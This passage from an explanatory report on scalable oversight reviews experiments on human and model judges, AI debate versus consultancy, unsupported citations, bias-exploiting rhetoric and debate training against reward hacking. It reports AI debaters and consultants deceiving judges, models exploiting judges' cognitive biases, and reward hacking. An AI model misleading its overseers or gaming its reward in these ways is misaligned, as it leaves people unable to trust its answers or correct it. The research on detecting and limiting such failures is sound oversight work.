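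People were about equally accurate with the paragraphs (73%) and the explanations (74%), and they took one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with paragraphs. But the two groups made different mistakes. The next table splits the claims by whether GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict, and uses the same split for people who never saw that explanation.

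| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who read the paragraphs with no help from GPT-3.5. Their false acceptance rate was 65%, compared with 46% for the unaided group. The groups were small, so each figure in the last column has a standard error of 4 to 7 points, but the gap is too large to ignore.

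Adding the explanation to the paragraphs seems to have reduced their benefit, since accuracy on those claims was 43% with both and 54% with the paragraphs alone. The difference could be due to chance, but Parrish and colleagues also saw a small drop when they added arguments to quotations. In a more recent experiment at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues found that people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its verdict and explanation.

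Explanations for both sides removed most of the over-reliance, but people could no longer just follow the verdict, and they became less accurate on the claims that GPT-3.5 had got right. They most often decided by which side sounded stronger (about 42% of cases). When the two explanations agreed on a fact, people often relied on that instead, which is a better test.

If the rates in the table stayed the same for models of different accuracy, judging with the explanation would work best only when the model is right between about 70% and 73% of the time. Below that range, people would do better overall with the paragraphs, and above it, accepting every answer without judging would beat both. These thresholds are rough and would differ for other people and models. Still, an explanation that makes people agree with the model nearly all the time can't improve much on simply accepting its answers,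 and it takes a minute to read.

The participants' comments suggest how they caught bad explanations. Among people who saw only an explanation and correctly rejected it, about 41% of the comments pointed to a contradiction within it. One explanation called a claim false while listing facts that showed it was true. Today's models contradict themselves far less often than GPT-3.5 did, so judges can probably use that clue much less often. People who also had the Wikipedia paragraphs mostly relied on those instead, and the paragraphs are just as informative when the model is more fluent.

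The search for evidence can miss what the judge needs. The ten paragraphs it found contained everything needed to check the claim in only 81.5% of cases. People with any kind of help were less accurate in the other cases, and so was GPT-3.5.

### Do the sources that models cite support their claims?

Many AI systems now search the web and attach links to their answers. A link helps the judge only if the linked page supports the claim, though it looks like evidence either way.

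Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For each cited claim they recorded whether the link opened, whether the page was about the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. These are the results for some of the stronger models:

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
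| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A judge who checks only that the linked page is relevant would pass about 94% of GPT-5.4's citations. If every page that supports a claim is also on topic, about half of those passes would be mistakes, compared with about a fifth for Claude Opus 4.5. All these models now have successors, but GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and the newer of the two Opus models did worse than the older one, so a judge shouldn't assume that newer releases will fix the problem.

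When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that were supported by the sources it cited fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still opened and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that the models had too much material to keep track of which source contained what. A long report with dozens of links can therefore look more thorough even though its sources support a smaller share of its claims.

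However, the scores may be too low. A language model graded the citations after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments. It failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it, or left it unclear whether the claim was supported, so a claim may be true even if its citation failed. When a link came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, though the writer may have meant it only for the last one. Longer reports might contain more such sentences, which could explain some of the decline in scores with more searching.

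Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The definition of support clearly matters a lot, so a tester should measure support on the kind of question they care about instead of relying on a published rate.

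The same paper distinguishes sources that don't exist from sources that exist but don't support the claim. A program can find many of the first kind by trying the links, but finding the second kind requires reading the page. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that training based on people's preferences usually skips that laborious step, so it can reward answers that merely look well sourced.

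### Designing what the judge sees

The judge should see quotations before any explanation, and a program should first confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the source. This check removes invented quotations with almost no effort. The judge also needs the surrounding paragraph, ideally one click away, because a genuine quotation can stop just before the words that change its meaning. For answers from the web, the tester should ask the model for the exact sentence that supports each claim, because with only a link the judge has to search a whole page.

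Because the model selects the quotations, the judge may see three that have been checked and are accurate, yet support a wrong answer, and never learn that the next page of the source refutes it. When the stakes justify it, the tester can also ask for the best quotation against the answer or search the source independently.

It also makes sense for judges to record their own answer and confidence after reading the evidence but before seeing the model's verdict or explanation. None of the experiments described here tested that order, so it may not reduce over-reliance by much, but it is more certain to help with measurement. Suppose judges get 60 of 100 questions right at first and 70 right after seeing the model's explanation. They may have corrected 10 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 25 and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if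 they have the first answers, and the second group of judges would need much closer attention if the model became less reliable.

Asking judges to answer twice takes longer, and on a specialist question their first answer may be little better than a guess. A tester unsure whether the extra step is worthwhile can randomly assign it to half the judges and compare the two groups' final accuracy.

To measure false acceptances, the tester needs answers known to be wrong. These should be the model's own mistakes, shown with the explanations it wrote for them, since errors the tester makes up may be much easier to spot. With 100 wrong answers, each judged independently, the false acceptance rate has a standard error of about 5 points. That is enough to detect a rise like the one from 41% to 65%, but not a rise of a few points.

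The tester should report the false acceptance rate next to approval and the share of right answers accepted, and measure all three again whenever the display changes, as for a new model. In the Wikipedia experiment, a tester who looked only at overall accuracy and speed would have chosen the explanations, because judges were as accurate with them as with the paragraphs and read them much faster. But the false acceptance rate was 65% with explanations and 46% with paragraphs, which is a good reason to reconsider, especially if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

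## Letting two sides argue before a human judge

In the single-turn experiment, neither writer could respond to the other. A full *debate* lets each side attack what the other has said before the judge chooses between them.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most useful true information, so one wins and the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth, because the opponent will expose a lie. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

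One of their examples is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, but with two strong debaters that may not matter, because each will have raised the objection most likely to win.

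A short debate can in principle settle a question that would take the judge far too long to work through. Suppose one debater claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and the opponent disputes it. The first debater then has to say how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and the opponent picks one that is. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after about 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

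Irving and colleagues described this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge who can only do quick calculations can settle problems in the class NP by checking one proposed solution. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes all of NP and probably much more. The researchers called this an analogy because real debaters aren't perfect and real judges make mistakes.

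Their own experiment was very simple. A program tried to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two other programs took turns choosing them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name at the start. Accuracy fell to 74.4% if the dishonest program could change its claim as it went along, which is a good reason to make debaters commit to an answer.

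Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people, in which the debaters argued about a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge couldn't see. An honest debater might say that a certain spot was the cat's green eye. The liar could call it a blade of grass, but would then have to explain why there was no green above or below it. They found lying extremely difficult in this game, though they only played it informally.

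### How an experimental debate works

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned the proposal into an experiment with human debaters and stories from QuALITY. Later studies have borrowed much of their procedure:

1. The researchers take a hard question, its right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign one answer to each debater at random. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their answers, and even agree. Assigning them guarantees that exactly one debater is defending the right answer, so the researchers can count the judge's mistakes.
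2. The judge, who can't see the story, says how likely each answer seems. In 91% of debates this first estimate was between 45% and 55%.
3. Both debaters write an opening statement of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlights text that matches the story word for word. The judge sees neither statement until both are finished, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write.
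4. The judge comments, asks questions and gives new probabilities, which the debaters can see.
5. The judge either stops or pays a small penalty for another round, in which the debaters take turns and can answer each other.
6. When the judge stops, the latest probabilities become the verdict.

The judge's score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Leaving out the penalty, a judge who gave the right answer 90% scores −0.15, one who gave it 50% scores −1, and one who gave it 10% scores −3.3.

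This *logarithmic score* rewards honesty about uncertainty. If a judge is 80% sure, reporting 80% scores −0.72 on average. Reporting 99% averages −1.34, which is worse than the −1 for admitting complete ignorance, because the occasional confident mistake is penalized so heavily.

The penalty gives the judge a reason to end the debate. A judge who is 95% sure can expect to score about −0.29, so another round is worthwhile only if it is likely to cut that loss by at least a sixth. At 99.5%, the expected loss is smaller than the penalty, so even a round that settled the question wouldn't be worth it. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. Debaters have no penalty for length, because it would encourage a losing debater to give up early.

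Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one informed party argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question them. The consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time and has twice as much space as each debater, so the judge receives as much text per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

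### One null result and two positive ones

Parrish and colleagues had already let debaters reply in their two-turn experiment of 2022. They hired ten professional writers to use new quotations to attack the arguments from the single-turn experiment. The 16 judges were the better half of the participants in a pilot. They had five minutes per judgment and could always see the passage and the quotations, but they saw the arguments and replies only some of the time.

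Judges could abstain, and at first the scoring made it worthwhile to answer if they were at least 60% sure. They answered correctly 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments. Wrong answers rose from 17.5% to 20.7%. Parrish and colleagues then changed the scoring to raise the confidence threshold to 75%. Judges abstained more, and about 83% of the answers they gave were correct, with or without arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

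A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges. Most of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and they took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was significant (*p* = 0.04), but its standard error is about 5 points, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger than 10 points. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for consultancies.

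When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted only about a third as much new material per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did. Adding an opposing debater helps less when judges can already spot a consultant's lies.

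Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from models. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a copy of the model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and the judges never saw the story. In the final test, 21 human judges, trained and selected from a group of 30, made 953 judgments. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

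Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy in this experiment. Judges were right more often when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. That implies they were right on only about 77% of the rest.

When judges in the NYU experiment were at least 95% confident in human debates, they were right only 88% of the time. Their average score across human debates was −0.89, slightly better than the −1 they would have scored by giving each answer 50% at the start and leaving. In the other three conditions, the average score was worse than −1.

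About two dozen of the verdicts in the human debates were wrong. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of these cases, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could reply to the other. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of the mistakes.

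### Why the results differ

These are the main figures, all from human judges choosing between two answers:

| Experiment | What the judge could read | Comparison | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Passage for five minutes, quotations | 74.8%, no arguments | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | Advocates' statements and quotations | 74%, consultancy | 84% |
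| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Advocates' statements and quotations | 80%, consultancy | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Advocates' statements and quotations | 78%, consultancy; 60%, no help | 88% |

One important difference was whether the judges could read the passage. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look for the answer themselves, with quotations to guide them, so they needed the debaters less. The judges in the other two studies knew only what the debaters told them about the story. Arguments can help more in that setting, which is also closer to judging a system that knows things people don't.

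The debaters' skill also seems to have mattered, judging by the difference between GPT-4 in the NYU experiment and the more carefully optimised GPT-4-Turbo. But poor writing probably doesn't explain the null result, because when Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of their writers' arguments, the average was above seven out of ten.

Michael and colleagues also credit their longer debates and the judges' chance to ask questions, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) repeats this explanation. The evidence for these two causes is weaker. Khan and colleagues found no benefit from questions, and extra rounds didn't help the language models they also used as judges. A debater who expects another round may still write more carefully, but none of these experiments tested that separately with human judges.

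The most important change between the studies was in what they compared. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the passage and both sides' quotations. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues asked whether two advocates are better than a single advocate who argues for the wrong answer half the time, a setup called consultancy. Their results can both be right, because debate can beat consultancy by showing the judge the best evidence for both answers, even if the arguing adds nothing.

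Neither of the positive studies gave human judges the quotations from both sides without the arguments, which would have shown whether the arguments themselves helped. Khan and colleagues tried this with a language model as judge, and it was more accurate with the quotations alone. That agrees with what Parrish and colleagues found in people, so the quotations may well account for much of debate's success.

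The consultancy figure also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Human consultants at NYU deceived the judge 40% of the time when defending a wrong answer. The overall accuracy of 74% then implies that judges accepted about 88% of right answers. If a consultant were right 90% of the time and these two rates stayed the same, judges would be correct about 85% of the time, as often as with debate. But they would still accept 40% of wrong answers, while judges of debates chose the wrong answer only 16% of the time. The case for debate is therefore stronger when wrong answers are common or especially harmful.

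Khan and colleagues' human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly. A language model that was given the full story answered 92.5% correctly, so the judges would have done better by accepting its answers. Debate is meant for cases where nobody knows whether the model is that accurate, or whether it will give the best answer it can.

### When nobody can check the evidence

All of these experiments used stories, and software could confirm that a quotation came from the text. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story that supported the wrong answer, and a judge who had never seen the text couldn't tell.

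Some arguments also can't be refuted by quoting a single sentence. Michael and colleagues describe experiments that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano published in 2020, which used physics questions with counterintuitive answers. A dishonest debater could produce a long argument with many steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could say with confidence which step was wrong. This challenges the idea that lies are easier to refute than to tell. The NYU experiment had little trouble of this kind, but its debaters needed to reveal only 3.5% of the story on average. A few lines may not settle a dispute over a long calculation or a large body of research.

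### Judges who already have an opinion

Few people have strong views about a science-fiction story they haven't read, but Irving and colleagues worried that on other subjects people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. They suggested a majority vote of several judges as one possible remedy.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged whether claims were true, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant and judged again. The consultant was right half the time. The models could cite reference sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

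| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both the mainstream group and the sceptics. The paper emphasises the comparison with consultancy instead. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for the mainstream group, but only 4.7 points higher for the sceptics, which was not significant. This comparison makes debate look much less useful to sceptics because the consultant made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate.

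A single persuasive adviser can talk a judge out of a right answer. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they ended with the right answer only 49% of the time. Among people with mainstream views, 23% of all consultancy sessions changed a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates. Hearing the other side seems to have protected people from this.

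### A gain that still leaves judges close to guessing

The most recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), used claims about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had funded research into them and given up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, and neither the debaters nor the judges had a hidden text. The 507 human participants were spread over five experiments, and only 92 were in the basic debate condition.

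Those 92 people were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, a significant gain. The 80 people who questioned a consultant were right 51.3% of the time before and 48.8% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If some of that was bad luck, a second guess would have raised the score even without the debate. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one.

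Even so, a final accuracy of 57.6% is a weak reason to trust a verdict. With 92 people, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 68%, so the result was not clearly better than guessing. Most of those who began with the wrong answer, 35 out of 54, still had it at the end. Across all 92 people, average confidence after the debate was 68%, about ten points above their accuracy.

Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time, and that such a judge is right 57.6% of the time on right and wrong answers alike. An answer that the judge accepts is then right 92% of the time, and one that the judge rejects is still right 87% of the time. The verdict would hardly ever give someone a reason to change their decision about whether to use the answer.

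Keeping only the most confident judgments improved accuracy, but a quarter of those judgments were still wrong. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate group with people who had read a debate before a group discussion. Accuracy after reading the debate was 61.3% across this pool, and 75% among the 28% of judgments made with at least 85% confidence.

The best human result was 65.3%, from groups of three judges whose votes counted for more if they were more confident. The same groups would have scored 45.8% before the debate. An ordinary majority vote scored 62.5%. The researchers formed the 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the members never met or knew that they were voting.

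Weighted voting added only about 4 points, since individuals in the similar pool already scored 61.3%. If three judges with that accuracy made unrelated mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 67% of the time. The actual majority vote did less well, perhaps because a misleading debate tends to mislead everyone who reads it, although with 72 groups the difference could be chance. Letting people discuss the question after a debate didn't help either, as their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

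This setting was harder for judges than the story experiments in that they had no shared text and no tool for confirming quotations, so they had to decide which of two well-informed strangers to believe. The results don't show that human judges would do as badly with evidence they could check.

### An advantage from style alone

A debate can also go wrong because one side argues in a more appealing way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), using detective stories whose culprit was known. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers gave both models the same evidence and instructed them not to invent any. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, such as a tendency to mistake presentation for quality. They gave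 this advantage to the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others.

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The advantage shifted verdicts towards the favoured side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Moving the advantage from one side to the other would therefore change each side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points.

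Liu and colleagues tested four types of bias. The estimated shifts ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own. Each type had far fewer judges than the whole study, so the data support an overall effect but don't show which types cause it.

The way the researchers selected the dialogues probably made the effect larger. They showed each rewritten debate to six language models, compared the verdicts with those on the original version, and kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the favoured side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6-point figure is therefore an estimate for rhetoric that had already worked on at least one model, and an average attempt would probably do less. However, training debaters to win could select arguments in much the same way, so the figure is still a useful warning. The researchers told the models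 how to argue and didn't test whether models would learn these methods by themselves.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as an effect of speaking order, but the honest side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so one pair of stories may have been harder. The two figures suggest that overall accuracy was only a little above 50%, even though every participant heard both sides.

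People who correctly identified the side with the advantage chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but they were asked which side had the advantage only after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have just rejected. A more promising clue is that participants who cited physical evidence to explain their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. A tester could ask some randomly chosen judges to list the physical evidence before deciding and see whether they do better.

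### What to decide before the first debate

The tester should first write down how to choose the two answers. Using the most tempting wrong answer makes the test hard, while a random one may make debate look better than it is. If debate will be used to check a real model's answers, the wrong answers should include that model's mistakes.

Each question needs at least two debates, with the debaters swapping answers between debates, so that the more skilful debater doesn't always defend the correct answer. The speaking order should also vary between debates on the same question. Both sides should have the same limits on words and verified quotations. Each judge should see only one debate about any given text, since an earlier one may give away the answer.

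Letting the judge decide when to stop the debate saves time, but the judge should have to hear at least one round of replies first. Judges who change their minds should also have to wait one more round, because the other side hasn't yet had a chance to answer their new reasoning. In the NYU experiment, a third of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after the opening statements or immediately after switching sides, a problem that doesn't arise when the number of rounds is fixed.

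The judge should give a probability before the debate and another at the end. The tester should decide in advance what probability counts as accepting an answer and how to treat undecided cases. Choosing the threshold afterwards makes it easy to find one that makes the method look better than it is. If judges will vote, the tester should also form the groups and set the weights in advance.

The choice of comparison groups matters even more. The tester should assign judges to them at random and use the same questions throughout:

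| Group | What the judge sees | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The question and both answers | How much judges know or can guess |
| Quotations only | Both debaters' quotations, without their arguments | Whether arguing adds anything to the evidence |
| One advocate | The case for a single answer | Whether having an opponent helps |
| Source only | The original text, for as long as a debate takes to read | Whether judges would do better to read it themselves |

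The group with one advocate should hear wrong answers half the time, so that there are enough of them to measure the false acceptance rate. The tester can then calculate how well judges would do at the real model's expected error rate. The results should also include the model's own accuracy, which the tester can measure without judges.

If the budget allows only one comparison with debate, and the source has passages worth quoting, it should be with the group that sees only the quotations. The quotations take almost no extra work to produce once the debates exist, and the positive studies didn't run this comparison with human judges. It needs a reasonable number of people, though. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 84% against 74% requires about 260 independent judgments in each group, more than Michael and colleagues had in either of theirs.

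## Using weaker models as judges, and training models by debate

Human judges are too slow and expensive for many experiments researchers would like to run. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analyses 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from language models. The debates that helped the people had mixed effects on the models. Training requires even faster verdicts, because the developer has to score each batch of answers before the model can learn from it.

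Researchers therefore often use a weaker language model as the judge in place of a person. This assumes that the model makes the same mistakes as people, which is a big assumption. A model judge often shares other models' mistakes, as the earlier comparison of 71 models showed, and it may be gullible in ways that people aren't. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model judge that believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. In the New York University experiment, human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived human judges only 40% of the time. A judge that believes almost anything a consultant says will make debate look very good compared with consultancy.

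*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tried to fix this by training a calibrated judge, whose stated probabilities roughly match how often it is right. Debate still did best, and according to the talk, it was the only method for which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

How a model judge compares with human judges matters less when the model's ratings replace human ones, as in *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). The developer then needs to know how accurate the judge is, and whether it stays accurate while another model is trained to get high ratings from it.

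### Debate against a judge answering alone

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest early comparison. It covered nine tasks, including reading, mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions per task. Each question offered the right answer and a random wrong one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

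Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers the question without help is harder to beat.

On the three tasks with an article that only the debaters could read, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves, so debate passed on only some of the missing information.

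On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate significantly helped only one judge, GPT-3.5. It made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it made both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. The result for Gemini 1.5 Pro is weak evidence about supervising a stronger model, because the debaters were also Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the image questions, judges were about as accurate with debate as when they answered alone.

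Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the arguing model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. On the five text tasks, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 84%. When the model argued alone, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. When an opponent argued the other side, judges were much better at spotting wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. This tradeoff makes more sense in training than in everyday use, because in training each wrong answer the judge accepts rewards the model for a mistake.

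Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or made its judgments worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers trained these models mainly to answer questions, and that training them to judge debates would help. They used no human judges, so they couldn't test whether people have the same difficulty.

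### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for results like these. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A strong model proposed a solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge could see the whole problem, the solution and the arguments. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Neither role required the model to argue for an answer it assessed as wrong.

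The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*. For right answers, the F1 score is

2*R*/(2*R* + *M*)

where *R* is the number of right answers accepted and *M* is the total number of mistakes the judge made. The score for wrong answers uses the number of wrong answers rejected instead of *R*, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 out of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because the score for wrong answers is zero.

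| Task | Strong model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |

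The last two figures are not significantly different from zero. The first depends on the judge's instructions, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same.

The judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't explain the pattern, since the critic helped both the best and the worst solver among the judges. Elasky and colleagues compared how well the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones with how well the judge could after seeing only the problem and solution. The critic was clearly better in the first three pairs, slightly worse in the gpt-oss pair, and only 0.7 points better in the last pair.

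A judge who always defers to a critic becomes more accurate only if the critic is more accurate than the judge. Suppose that they each mark 100 answers as right or wrong, that each marks 80 correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32 answers, and each will be right about 16 of those. If the judge always defers to the critic, this corrects 16 mistakes and adds 16 new ones, so accuracy stays at 80%. If the critic instead marks 90 answers correctly, deferring corrects 18 mistakes and adds 8, so accuracy rises to 90%.

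Even a critic that is only as accurate as the judge helps a tester decide which verdicts to trust. When the judge and critic agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 of 68 cases), so the tester could send the 32 disagreements to an expert. A judge who checks the critic's reasons can also do better than one who always defers to the critic. If checking led to the right verdict on 24 of the 32 disagreements, overall accuracy would be 88%.

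The judges in the last two pairs mostly didn't check. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own working 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Judges in the first three pairs did their own working at least 78% of the time in every condition.

Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether the critic's margin or the judge's checking matters more, because they had only five pairs and the same two lacked both. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable overall.

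Even in the successful pairs, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have obtained almost equally good labels by using the critic's opinion without the judge. A separate judge is more valuable when the critic might be trying to mislead, but these critics were not trained to win.

Rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdicts. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A tester with a limited budget can therefore sensibly start with one independent critique. Before relying on it, the tester should test the critic and the unaided judge on answers already known to be right or wrong, and read some of the judge's responses to see whether the judge checks anything.

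### Training against a critic

A critic that helps an untrained judge may stop helping once the models learn what wins. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model in training gets higher rewards by exploiting mistakes in the scoring, without doing the task any better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether debate prevents this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the test problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

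The researchers compared three conditions:

- **Answer only.** The model gives a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- **Answer and critique.** A critic also responds to the solution before the judge decides.
- **Answer, critique and rebuttal.** The model replies to the critic before the judge decides.

The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six of them accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. A single model played both roles and learned from both. The researchers used the answer key to measure progress, but the training rewards in these three conditions didn't depend on it.

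They measured the judge's quality with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Two equally accurate judges can have very different coefficients. For example, in the earlier worked examples, the judge whose mistakes were independent of the model's mistakes had a coefficient of 0.33, while the one who shared many of the model's mistakes had a coefficient of only 0.04.

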